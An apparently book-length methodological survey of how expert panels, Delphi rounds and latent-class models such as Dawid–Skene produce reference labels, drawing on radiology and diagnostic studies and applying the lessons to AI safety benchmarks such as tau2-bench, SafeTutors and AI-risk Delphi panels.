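In *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists graded the same photographs, one panel in person and four through an online tool. Each remote panel's final grades agreed closely with those of the in-person panel, with weighted kappas above 0.9. Two of the remote panels used a rubric that broke the grade down into features of the disease, and they settled their disputes in fewer rounds. Such a rubric makes it easier to see whether graders disagree about what is in the photograph or about which grade it deserves.

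The high kappas are encouraging for safety benchmarks, whose experts often live in different places. But safety labels are often less like retinopathy grades, which have a well-established scale, than like the Eustachian tube diagnoses, where the specialists had no agreed definition of the condition.

### A second read without forced agreement

The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) let radiologists influence one another without requiring them to agree. Four radiologists each marked a scan alone, then reopened it with all four sets of marks displayed. They could tell which marks were their own, but not who had made the others. They could keep, delete or reclassify their own marks and add new ones, and the consortium recorded any remaining disagreement.

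On the first 30 scans, Armato and colleagues found that the average kappa between pairs of radiologists rose from 0.25 to 0.39. The radiologists added 350 marks to lesions they had originally left unmarked and removed 75 marks. Agreement on large nodules also increased:

| Radiologists who marked the lesion as a large nodule | Lesions before | Lesions after |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 24 | 27 |
| Three | 3 | 3 |
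| Two | 15 | 12 |
| One | 29 | 17 |
| Total | 71 | 59 |

The share of large nodules with unanimous support rose from 34% to 46%. About a third of this rise came from three additional unanimous nodules. The rest came from a smaller total, because 12 lesions that only one radiologist had called a large nodule no longer had any votes. The number of lesions with at least two votes stayed at 42.

On the second read, radiologists may have noticed things they had missed, or they may have copied their colleagues. Armato and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a radiologist who added a mark had overlooked the lesion or had seen it and decided not to mark it. The study also had no comparison group that reread the scans without seeing the others' marks, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

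For 29 lesions, the only radiologist who had made a mark removed it after seeing that nobody else had marked the lesion, while at least one colleague added a mark after seeing the original. The radiologists worked separately and had only one second read, so they never learned that they had influenced each other in opposite directions. A discussion or another round would have revealed this.

### Checking the labels for slips

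Complicated procedures create clerical errors. Armato and colleagues later checked the radiologists' final marks on 100 scans for seven kinds of likely mistake and sent each suspicious mark back to the radiologist who had made it. They found 105 issues on 45 of the scans, and the radiologists corrected 101 of the issues.

Many of these issues were marking errors rather than errors of medical judgment. In 28 cases, a radiologist had marked the same nodule more than once, and 16 marks were stray, such as one outside the lungs. In other cases, a radiologist had given one lesion two different categories or skipped a slice while outlining a nodule. After the corrections, 21 lesions that at least one radiologist had marked as a nodule no longer had any nodule marks. Without the corrections, a detection program that correctly ignored a stray click would have been penalized for missing a nodule.

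One of the seven checks flagged any lesion that three radiologists had marked as a large nodule and the fourth had not marked at all. When asked about the 21 such cases, the fourth radiologist changed the label in 17 and confirmed the omission in the other four. Those four were the only issues of the 105 that the radiologists left unchanged.

Armato and colleagues concede that this check could look like second-guessing, but note that a radiologist might have forgotten to save an outline. Some of the 17 changes may well have corrected such slips. But the check left out the reverse pattern, in which one radiologist marked a large nodule and the other three marked nothing, so it could only move labels towards the majority. If benchmark developers ask an outvoted clinician to reconsider a "safe" label, they should also ask about lone "unsafe" labels. They should include some undisputed items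 too, so that clinicians can't tell from a query that they are in the minority.

### What panel studies leave unreported

Most published panels are harder to assess than these. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) searched the literature to May 2012 and reviewed 81 studies in which a panel of experts made the final diagnosis. More than a third of the studies concerned psychiatric disorders, and half of those concerned dementia. The published descriptions of 67 studies (83%) left out key information that another team would need to repeat the procedure.

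The decision process was the least well documented part. Fifty-six studies described it incompletely, and only 29 studies explained what happened when panel members disagreed. Thirteen of those 29 resolved disagreements by discussion, 10 brought in another expert, three gave the panel more information, two took a vote, and one averaged the members' assessments. Reporting did not improve over the years the review covered.

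Bertens and colleagues also found that the term "consensus diagnosis" was ambiguous. Some researchers may have meant that the panel talked until everyone agreed, while others used it for any diagnosis a panel made. The same problem arises when a safety benchmark's developers report only that experts "resolved disagreements by consensus". That could mean a careful review of the evidence or a two-minute call in which the more senior person prevailed.

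Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used panels of two and 18 used panels of three. Bertens and colleagues consider these numbers low, given that researchers use panels because the diagnosis isn't straightforward. When two members disagree, neither has a majority, so a dispute they can't resolve needs another expert or a rule fixed in advance.

Only 17 of the 81 studies reported how reproducible the diagnoses were. Ten of these reported it for individual members' assessments, and only seven for the decisions of the panel as a whole. Bertens and colleagues suggest measuring the reproducibility of a panel's decisions by giving it a sample of the same patients again without showing it the earlier decisions. This is a useful check on consistency, but a panel that consistently makes the same mistakes would pass. Giving the patients to a different panel, as in the Eustachian tube study,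 is a harder test.

### How panels distort labels

The best evidence that panel members move towards one another's judgements comes from LIDC's second read. The radiologists were anonymous to one another and did not have to agree, yet they still removed 75 marks, some apparently because colleagues had not made the same mark. Radiologists might feel more pressure face to face, but LIDC did not test that. A study would need to plant some false marks to separate pressure from honest correction. If radiologists adopted the false marks nearly as often as real ones, the second read would be spreading errors.

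Deference to senior members is a plausible risk, but the evidence about it is weaker, and the studies cited here do not show how large the risk is. LIDC's radiologists were the most senior chest specialists at their institutions and did not know whose marks they were seeing, so the study can't show whether rank matters. Measuring deference requires each member's rank and their labels from before and after the discussion. Many panels never collect the labels from before. In the review by Bertens and colleagues, 24 studies reported that members assessed cases alone before any meeting, 11 started with a group meeting, and 46 did not report which they did.

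Arbitration builds in deference by making the senior reader's decision final. Whether this does harm depends on how accurate the senior reader is on difficult items, which the procedure cannot measure. Having a different arbiter settle some of the same disputes would at least show how much the labels depend on one person. The Wisconsin researchers made this comparison for whole runs of their procedure.

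Specialists can also agree because they follow the same convention. In the Eustachian tube study, the panels' diagnoses of a blocked tube matched patients' answers to symptom questionnaires but did not correlate significantly with most direct tests of whether the tube opened. The panels had not seen the results of most of those tests. Smith and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have relied too much on symptoms that other conditions also cause. Or the tests may have missed patients whose tubes are blocked only some of the time. If the panels relied too much on symptoms, a good new test would look inaccurate when compared with their diagnoses because it would not share that habit.

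Written conventions can have the same effect. A reading centre that trains its graders to treat a faint red dot as dust will produce very repeatable labels whether or not the rule is correct. The high kappas from Wisconsin don't rule this out, since all the readers worked at one centre.

There is clearer evidence that panels seldom reopen errors on which everyone agrees. When LIDC's radiologists read all 30 scans a second time, they found only one lesion that nobody had marked before, compared with 465 from the first read. This was partly because the consortium designed the second read to review existing marks, not to search again. But the earlier comparison of dental X-rays with tissue from cadavers shows that many errors can remain when readers agree that nothing is wrong, and more discussion of the disputed teeth would not find them.

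Panels also tend to discard their records of dissent. LIDC publishes each radiologist's final marks separately, which preserves more disagreement than a single consensus label would. But the public database includes only the marks as they stood after the second read, so researchers cannot tell from it which of the 27 unanimous nodules were unanimous from the start, or which radiologist removed a mark that a colleague then adopted. Storing the original labels costs almost nothing, and nobody can reconstruct them later if they are discarded.

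### Adjudication in AI evaluations

Some recent AI evaluations document their panels much better than the older medical studies did. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) built gold labels for tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agents can change a database, for example by cancelling a booking, and must follow a written policy. Two people labelled 120 conversations for whether the agent handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and changed data only when it should have.

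The annotators saw the policy, the full conversation and the changes to the database. They did not see the model's name, the benchmark's own answers or the verdicts of the automated evaluators that the study was comparing. They disagreed on at least one question for 62 of the 120 conversations. They then met to settle these disagreements, wrote a justification for each decision, and kept all the original labels for publication.

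This record also shows weaknesses in the procedure. One annotator was Im, who also designed the study, and the other worked at the same organisation. No third person settled the disputes, although more than half of the conversations needed adjudication. Withholding the evaluators' verdicts prevents the most direct form of bias, but two colleagues may still share assumptions about what good customer service looks like.

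Policy compliance was the hardest question. The annotators initially agreed on 65% of conversations, so they met once and decided that an agent complied if the final outcome followed the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake. When they labelled the conversations again, they agreed on 74%, but kappa stayed at 0.31 because both annotators were now calling more agents compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

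The new labeling rule also changed what the label means, because an agent that breaks a rule and then repairs the damage now counts as compliant. That may suit an organization that cares only about the outcome, but not an evaluation of whether agents can be trusted to follow instructions. This choice is rightly explained in the benchmark's documentation, since a user who saw only the final labels could easily misread them.

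*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI tutors undermine students' learning, sent far fewer items to a senior expert. Undergraduates checked whether the test questions were realistic, and doctoral students checked whether they targeted the intended risk. Groups of three online workers then judged the match to the intended risk again. Only 152 of the workers' 3,600 items (4.2%) went to a senior researcher. The undergraduates' and doctoral students' labels conflicted on another 57 of 1,500 items (3.8%). After the senior researcher reviewed these conflicts, 21 items were removed and 36 stayed in the benchmark with a flag.

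The workers may have disagreed on more than the 4.2% of items that were escalated. They could answer "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure", and an item went to the senior researcher only if all three workers gave different answers. If the vote was two to one, the majority answer stood. On tau2-bench, by contrast, a single disagreement on any of three questions triggered adjudication. An escalation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the escalation rule, and publishing the number of two-to-one votes alongside it would be more informative.

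Flagging the 36 items was a sensible compromise. Hazra and colleagues kept them because the questions were valid but could fit more than one risk category. Users can leave them out or analyse them separately, which they couldn't do if the senior researcher had just picked a category for each.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that goes further by separating the people who write the standards from those who apply them. Forum AI uses it to evaluate AI answers about the news. Senior experts first judge examples and explain their reasoning in interviews. A small internal group turns the interviews into written standards, and a largely different pool of experts uses these to label answers. A senior expert settles individual disputes. If experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team rewrites it.

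The procedure also allows for what Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", meaning deep disagreement between reasonable experts that clearer wording would not remove. These cases go to a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it can't agree. The category is useful, but the final label doesn't show which cases fell into it. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information and plan to mark ambiguous cases in future versions.

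Two experts who had not helped write the standards then applied them independently to new answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 on the type of source an answer cited, 0.72 on whether the answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 on the direction of any political lean. The team aims for at least 0.67. These figures are good evidence that people can follow the written standards without having helped write them.

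Consistent labels are not evidence that the standards are right. Under one neutrality rule, for example, a chatbot fails to be neutral if it refuses a user's request to argue for a political position. Two experts can apply this rule consistently even if one thinks a chatbot should be free to refuse. Goldfarb and colleagues say that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere, and they leave open whether an equally qualified panel would produce different labels.

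### Does discussion create false agreement?

Psychiatrists' ratings of chatbot replies about mental health are the hardest case for adjudication. Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreements to different clinical philosophies and argue that combining the ratings produces an "arithmetic compromise" that erases those differences. They expect the same problem with larger groups of annotators. They point out that psychiatrists often disagree even when they can see the patient. In field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual, kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder. Clinical guidelines offer limited help because they cover how to care for a patient over time, not how to rate a single chatbot reply.

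Discussion can also hide disagreement. If a panel must produce one label, a psychiatrist who thinks every chatbot should remind suicidal users that it is an AI may give in while still holding that view, and the published label will look like agreement. That label may mislead readers more than an average would, since they can at least see from a wide spread of scores that something is wrong.

But the psychiatrists in this study rated the replies independently, so their scores measure their disagreement before any discussion and can't show how a discussion would have changed it. A panel would probably have discovered within a few cases that its members were reading the "boundaries" scale differently, which might have resolved some of the disagreement.

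Defenders of panels can also point to Forum AI's procedure, in which repeated disputes lead to better standards. On this view, a discussion is useful mainly because it clarifies the rule, and the label on the disputed item matters less. The tau2-bench annotators found a rule that needed clarifying when they realised that the policy question did not cover mistakes the agent later corrected.

Their experience also shows why higher raw agreement doesn't settle the argument. They had become more lenient, but not much better at identifying the same violations. They may still have understood the policy differently or disagreed about how strictly an agent should follow it, and the agreement figures alone don't show which.

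A better test is to give the rewritten rule and new items to experts who did not attend the discussion. If the old rule was merely vague, their independent labels should agree much more closely than those of experts who use the old wording. Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement among newcomers who used the standards, but did not report how well similar experts agreed without them.

The experts should also answer two questions about each item, whether the reply meets the written rule and whether they consider it safe. Suppose all three psychiatrists agree that a reply lacks the reminder that the rule requires, but only one thinks this makes it unsafe. The rule has then removed the ambiguity, but the psychiatrists still differ in values. If they answer only the first question, the labels will be reliable but won't show that most of the panel disagrees with the rule.

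Researchers can test whether a discussion persuaded panel members by asking them to relabel some of the disputed items in private a few weeks later. A member who changed a label after noticing an overlooked sentence should keep the new label, while one who gave way to end an argument may return to the old one. Some members who gave way would remember the panel's decision and repeat it, so the test probably understates how often people only went along. The reasons members give for changing a label also help, since "I missed the user's second message" describes a correction, while "I can live with borderline" suggests a concession.

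A second panel offers another way to tell whether a dispute comes from differences in outlook or from a vague rule or overlooked fact. Suppose 60% of clinicians would call a certain kind of reply unsafe and 40% would call it safe, solely because of their outlook. A random panel of three would have a majority for "unsafe" about 65% of the time. If each panel adopts its majority's view as its consensus, two such panels will give the same label only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though each reports full agreement. In the second case, two panels given the clarified rule and the full conversation should agree far more often.

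## What Delphi rounds do to expert ratings

The Delphi method lets experts learn what their colleagues think without meeting them. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presented it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts by sending them a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback in between. The developers of a safety benchmark could use the method to agree on a rubric or to settle the gold labels, and the evidence for these two uses differs.

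### How the rounds work

The organisers of a Delphi study recruit a panel and send every member the same questionnaire, which each member answers alone. They then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and ask the same questions again. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires. The feedback centred on the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and the organisers invited anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer.

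The organisers also need a rule for stopping, which can be when the panel reaches consensus, when the answers stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds (*Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems*, 2025). *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) found that the spread of answers usually narrowed from round to round, so a panel that continues until it reaches consensus will often reach it even if no one has learned anything.

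Many studies use a modified form of Delphi that adds a discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies one such method, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), to AI risks. Experts make individual estimates, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. The discussion lets experts explain their reasons, but it can also bring back the pressure to conform of face-to-face panels.

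### One criterion, two rounds

Suppose nine clinicians are writing a rubric for chatbot replies. They rate the criterion "the chatbot reminds a suicidal user that it is an AI" from 1 (unimportant) to 9 (essential), and a rating of 7 or more counts as support. These are their invented ratings:

| | Ratings | Median | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 5 of 9 (56%) |
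| Round two | 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 7 | 7 of 9 (78%) |

After round one, the organisers report a median of 7, with the middle half of the ratings between 6 and 8. They ask the three clinicians outside that range to explain their ratings. The one who gave a 3 writes that a reminder could feel like a rejection to someone who has just confided in the chatbot, and keeps the 3. The one who gave a 5 moves to 7 and the one who gave a 9 moves to 8, both without comment. A clinician who gave a 6 also moves to 7.

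Support for the criterion rose by 22 percentage points, even though the only argument anyone offered was against it. The median didn't change, so the panel gave the same answer with more agreement.

Whether this counts as consensus depends on the threshold. The software study counts an item as agreed when more than 51% of experts give it one of the top two scores on a five-point scale. Under a similar rule, the criterion would pass in round one. In round two it would pass a 70% rule but still fail an 80% rule. The panel is so small that one more clinician moving from 6 to 7 would raise support to 89%, enough to pass the 80% rule.

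Dropout can also produce consensus. If two of the four clinicians who gave less than a 7 leave after round one and nobody else changes a rating, support rises to five out of seven, or 71%, which meets the 70% rule. Organisers should therefore report the ratings given by people who left.

They can also test whether panel members change their ratings because of the arguments or only because of the numbers. Half the members, chosen at random, would see only the median and the range, and the other half only the written arguments. If the first half converged as much as the second, the arguments would probably not be needed to explain the convergence.

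### Does the method make answers more accurate?

RAND tested the method on almanac-style questions with known answers. In the experiments, reported in *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), 14 groups of students gave about 13,000 answers. Face-to-face discussion reduced the accuracy of the groups' estimates more often than it improved it.

In *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, Sackman (1974) judged the method by the standards of social experiments and test design. Sackman called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Defenders replied that badly run studies were not a fair test of the method. That defence is reasonable, but it still requires evidence that well-run studies work.

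The best summary of the evidence is a later review by Rowe and Wright (1999), *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individuals' separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

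The 12 to 2 result is stronger evidence than the 5 to 1 result. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. Counting wins also leaves out how large the improvements were. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that there are few validation studies and that they often omit the conditions under which the panels worked. This makes it hard to tell which part of the procedure helps.

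One likely explanation is that people who don't know an answer change it more readily than people who do, which moves the group's answer closer to the truth. This could happen when some of the clinicians rating a reply realise they have misremembered a guideline. The explanation is less plausible when they disagree about values, because a clinician who learns that most colleagues disagree has learned nothing new about the reply.

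### Definitions and individual cases in medical imaging

In imaging, researchers commonly use Delphi to agree on definitions, criteria and reporting terms. Mese, Akinci D’Antonoli and Bluethgen (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, used it to write a checklist for reporting studies of AI models, including imaging models.

*A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026) concerns robots that help doctors remove blood clots from the brain under X-ray guidance. Its panel answered three rounds of questions between May and September 2024, on topics including standard test setups for the robots. The organisers dropped a question once 80% agreed on it. For the remaining questions, they told the panel what percentage had agreed so far. The percentage doesn't show why members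 agreed, so a member who changes sides after seeing it may just be joining the majority.

Researchers sometimes use such agreements as a reference standard for AI. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compares models' answers with statements from a three-round Delphi that 77 surgeons began and 58 finished. A statement had strong agreement if at least 75% of respondents endorsed it. Statements with 50–75% went to another round, where 66% was enough for "moderate agreement". According to the paper, matching these statements shows agreement with a particular panel's opinion but doesn't prove that an answer is clinically right.

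Labelling individual cases by Delphi is rarer, perhaps because it takes so much expert time. *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists’ Viewing Patterns* uses diagnoses of 240 skin biopsies by three specialists, who first read every slide alone and then spent six full days together at a shared microscope. The paper describes this as a modified Delphi approach, but the shared sessions left little of the anonymity that Delphi normally provides.

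In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease from written case histories and brain MRI scans. They worked alone first and then met to settle their differences. Average agreement rose from 52% to 94%. The experts must have been overconfident in some of their initial diagnoses, because their average confidence was 85% when they agreed only about half the time. The meeting may have corrected some mistakes, but average confidence did not rise, so there is no sign that the experts found the final diagnoses more convincing.

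Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, offer better evidence because they ran two separate panels on the same 1,100 chest X-rays. Their procedure had anonymous readers and repeated rounds, though they didn't call it Delphi. Three radiologists from each panel read every image alone. Where they disagreed, they took turns relabelling the image online, and could see one another's labels and comments but not names. Within the panels, 88% of disagreements disappeared in two rounds.

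The more important question is whether the two panels ended up with the same labels. These are the Krippendorff's alphas:

| Finding | Two individual radiologists | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, one positive reading is enough | Two panels, after the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
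| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Air around the lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The rounds clearly improved on a majority vote for fractures and fluid in the lungs. They did not clearly improve on it for nodules or air around the lung, although each panel had resolved most of its disagreements about these findings. In one image, each panel resolved an internal disagreement about air around the lung, but the two panels reached opposite conclusions. A benchmark developer with only one panel would have seen a consensus and had no reason to doubt it.

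Radiologists disagreed about fractures mostly because some had missed them. A radiologist who had missed a broken rib usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. Counting a fracture as present whenever any one reader saw it worked just as well and required no further rounds. Disagreements about enlarged hearts were instead about how large is too large. In one case, the lone dissenter measured the heart against the chest and convinced the other two. A median rating alone cannot convey that kind of reason. Duggan and colleagues conclude that subjective findings need labelling guidelines that specify the intended interpretation.

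### Who sits on panels about AI safety

Most of the recent Delphi studies on AI risk ask experts to rank dangers, choose harm categories or estimate probabilities. They lose people at every stage:

| Study | Subject | Invited | Took part | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Severity of 24 AI risks | 826 by direct invitation or nomination | 272, including other volunteers | 214 |
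| Bolpagni and colleagues | Disclosures a chatbot should watch for | 336 | 52 | 39 |
| Sul and Kim | Language models in healthcare | 20 selected | 17 | 16 |
| Murray and colleagues | Help that AI gives to malware writers | 20 | 11 accepted | 7 |

The largest of these studies is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds between September and November 2025, rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures.

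These figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. More rounds would not remove a bias that most of the panel shares.

Saeri and colleagues set a strict consensus rule for two other questions, who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. At least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of actor and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those at "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap may come from the scale, because everyone who thinks an actor is at least extremely vulnerable has to choose the same top score. The later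 questionnaires also came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in. This saved time, but it makes an unchanged answer weak evidence that the expert had thought again.

The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity, and the panel did not agree on the severity scale. The top level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an authoritarian lock-in, and the researchers acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. They suggest a separate Delphi to settle the scale. The study also did not cover which countermeasures would work, and it omitted harm to AI systems from the main figures because the experts had interpreted those questions inconsistently.

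*Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions* (Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a safety rubric. Over two rounds, a panel chose which user disclosures a mental-health chatbot should watch for and how it should respond. The study kept an item if at least 70% of the panel rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 and the interquartile range was below 2, which left fourteen areas. The panel wanted the chatbot to give emergency contacts for suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and abuse, but considered empathetic listening enough for loneliness.

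About 94% of the panel was Italian and nearly 90% were clinical psychologists, most of them early in their careers. The panel included no computer scientists. Bolpagni and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be wary of automation, and that the people who stayed to the end may have been the most committed, which could have biased the results towards referral to a human.

The panel's treatment of psychosis is hard to follow. The results section lists psychotic symptoms among the items removed in round two, but the final table ranks them third in priority. The first round had split psychosis into two items, so perhaps only the one on hallucinations and delusions was removed. The stated reason was that chatbots could not reliably detect distorted thinking from text. That is a judgement about the technology, and language models have improved greatly since the researchers recruited the panel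 in October 2024. A rubric should not omit a harm because older chatbots would have missed it. The study also did not cover harms that the chatbot itself causes, such as reinforcing a delusion, which a safety benchmark would need to test for first.

A consensus threshold can remove most of the harms from a list. In *Consensus on the Potential of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Sul and Kim, 2025), an item was accepted only if at least 12 of the 16 Korean experts rated it 4 or 5 and the ratings were close together. The experts accepted 14 of 15 uses for language models and 10 of 13 benefits, but only 5 of 21 risks. No more than half of them endorsed some of the risks, including misdiagnosis caused by inaccurate results. The panel rated uses, benefits and risks only once each, so a difference in the number of rounds cannot explain the gap.

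The other common use is to estimate a quantity. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts how likely criminals would be to create working malware with an AI model that could solve a given hacking task. They used the IDEA protocol, with five minutes of discussion per task, and averaged the final estimates instead of seeking consensus. The experts' estimates differed widely. In conversations after the workshop, the researchers learned that two experts had misread the question, so they excluded those experts' answers. The discussion is partly meant to clear up ambiguous wording, but here it evidently didn't do so in time.

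*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used two written rounds with nine experts, whom the researchers describe as a convenience sample. Each expert had to give 50 estimates for one ransomware scenario alone. Biological weapons offer far less incident data for checking such estimates, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls for panels that include weapons and biodefence specialists as well as biosecurity experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, gives an invented example in which eight experts use a modified Delphi to decide which test scores indicate a dangerous level of biological knowledge. Such a threshold could trigger real safety measures, and it would depend heavily on which eight experts were chosen.

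### Delphi for the rubric, other procedures for the labels

Benchmark developers could use Delphi to settle the rubric and then have clinicians label the replies independently, with adjudication for disputes. This would take less work than using Delphi for the labels too. Fifteen experts rating 20 criteria over three rounds produce 900 ratings, but rating 1,000 replies the same way would take 45,000.

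In Delphi rounds, anonymous written arguments can expose a vague criterion, and junior members can object to it without contradicting a senior colleague in public. But a summary of scores won't show a clinician which line of a conversation they overlooked. Somebody has to point to the line, as the radiologists did with missed fractures. If developers use rounds to rate individual replies, the feedback should include comments but not the verdict of any system under test, because that verdict would bias the raters.

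Workable rubrics can also be written without Delphi. Bentley and colleagues based theirs on research, clinical guidelines, public comments and consultation meetings, and their clinicians then labelled conversations independently. The rubric for *K-Bench* (2026), another mental-health benchmark, came from a panel of ten that met about once a fortnight. The panel included two AI developers and people who had been patients, perspectives that Bolpagni and colleagues' panel mostly lacked. Nobody has shown that anonymous rounds would have produced a better rubric in either case.

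Experts may also agree on the wording of a criterion and still apply it differently. The two radiologists who labelled RadSaFE-200 worked from the same written rules and agreed on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. A Delphi panel should therefore try out each draft criterion on real replies between rounds. If its members rate a criterion highly but label the replies differently, the criterion needs revision.

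Developers still need a rule for combining the item labels, and that rule can undo the work on the rubric. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, had experts rate possible actions on a nine-point scale adapted partly from a RAND method for judging whether treatments are appropriate. The experts agreed on whether an action was appropriate 95.5% of the time. But a model's recommendation counted as severely harmful only if every rater called it severe; otherwise, it dropped by one level. As with the three clinicians' votes earlier, requiring unanimity removes false alarms but also misses many real dangers.

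The most serious risk in using Delphi for a rubric is that the consensus threshold removes the harms experts disagree about. Under Sul and Kim's rule, a benchmark would have kept about three quarters of the proposed benefits and dropped about three quarters of the risks. Developers can avoid this by keeping the rejected criteria in a separate part of the rubric, along with the votes and the arguments on each side. Clinicians would also label every reply on those criteria, so users could see whether a model that passes the agreed criteria fails the contested ones.

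## Estimating accuracy without a gold label

A latent-class model infers the labels and each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement, whereas votes, discussions and Delphi rounds end with people choosing a label. The melioidosis study described earlier used such a model to estimate how many cases bacterial culture misses, although no error-free test existed for comparison. Safety benchmark developers could apply the same method to clinicians, automated judges or both. The results depend on an assumption about how the raters' errors are related, and with only three raters the data can't test it.

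### How agreement can reveal accuracy

In an invented example, three automated judges label 1,000 replies, of which 200 are unsafe. Judges A and B each have 70% sensitivity, judge C has 90%, and all three have 95% specificity. Their errors are conditionally independent, meaning unrelated once the true label is fixed. The developer knows only which judges flagged each reply.

Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns. Seven of their frequencies are free to vary, and the eighth follows because they must add up to 100%. The model also has seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. If y_k is 1 when judge k flags a reply and 0 otherwise, the probability of a pattern is

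P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = π ∏ Se_k^(y_k) (1 − Se_k)^(1 − y_k) + (1 − π) ∏ (1 − Sp_k)^(y_k) Sp_k^(1 − y_k).

The first term is the chance that the reply is unsafe and gets these verdicts, and the second is the chance that it is safe and gets them. For a reply that only C flags, the sum is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.052, or about 52 replies in 1,000. Multiplying these probabilities over all the replies gives the likelihood, and fitting the model means finding the seven values that maximize it.

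With seven frequencies and seven unknowns, the model is "just identified". *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) derives the solution directly from the two-way and three-way associations between the raters. The two-way associations show who is most accurate. In the example, A and B jointly flag 10% of replies, 6.8 percentage points more than expected by chance. A and C overlap by 8.8 points more than chance, and so do B and C. Each excess equals π(1 − π) times the product of the two judges' Youden's indices, so C must have the highest index. The three-way association then gives the prevalence.

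The same frequencies would also arise if 80% of replies were unsafe and all three judges usually gave the wrong verdict. Researchers rule this out by assuming that the judges do better than chance.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene published the standard way of fitting such a model in 1979. Their algorithm alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the raters' error rates:

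1. Give each reply a provisional probability of being unsafe, such as the share of judges who flagged it.
2. Estimate the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity from these probabilities. A reply with a probability of two thirds counts as two thirds of an unsafe reply and one third of a safe one.
3. Use Bayes' rule and the new estimates to recalculate each reply's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

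In the example, the probabilities change as follows:

| Flagged by | Replies | Starting probability | After one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 88 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| A and B only | 12 | 67% | 89% | 84% |
| C and one other | 79 | 67% | 91% | 95% |
| A only or B only | 81 | 33% | 16% | 10% |
| C only | 52 | 33% | 20% | 31% |
| Nobody | 688 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

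The algorithm estimates C's sensitivity at 82% in the first round and 87% in the second, and ends at the correct value of 90%. It gives a reply a 10% chance of being unsafe if only A flags it and 31% if only C does, whereas a majority vote would treat the two cases alike. With a 50% cut-off, the final labels are the same as the majority's, but a developer who keeps the probabilities can see which labels are doubtful.

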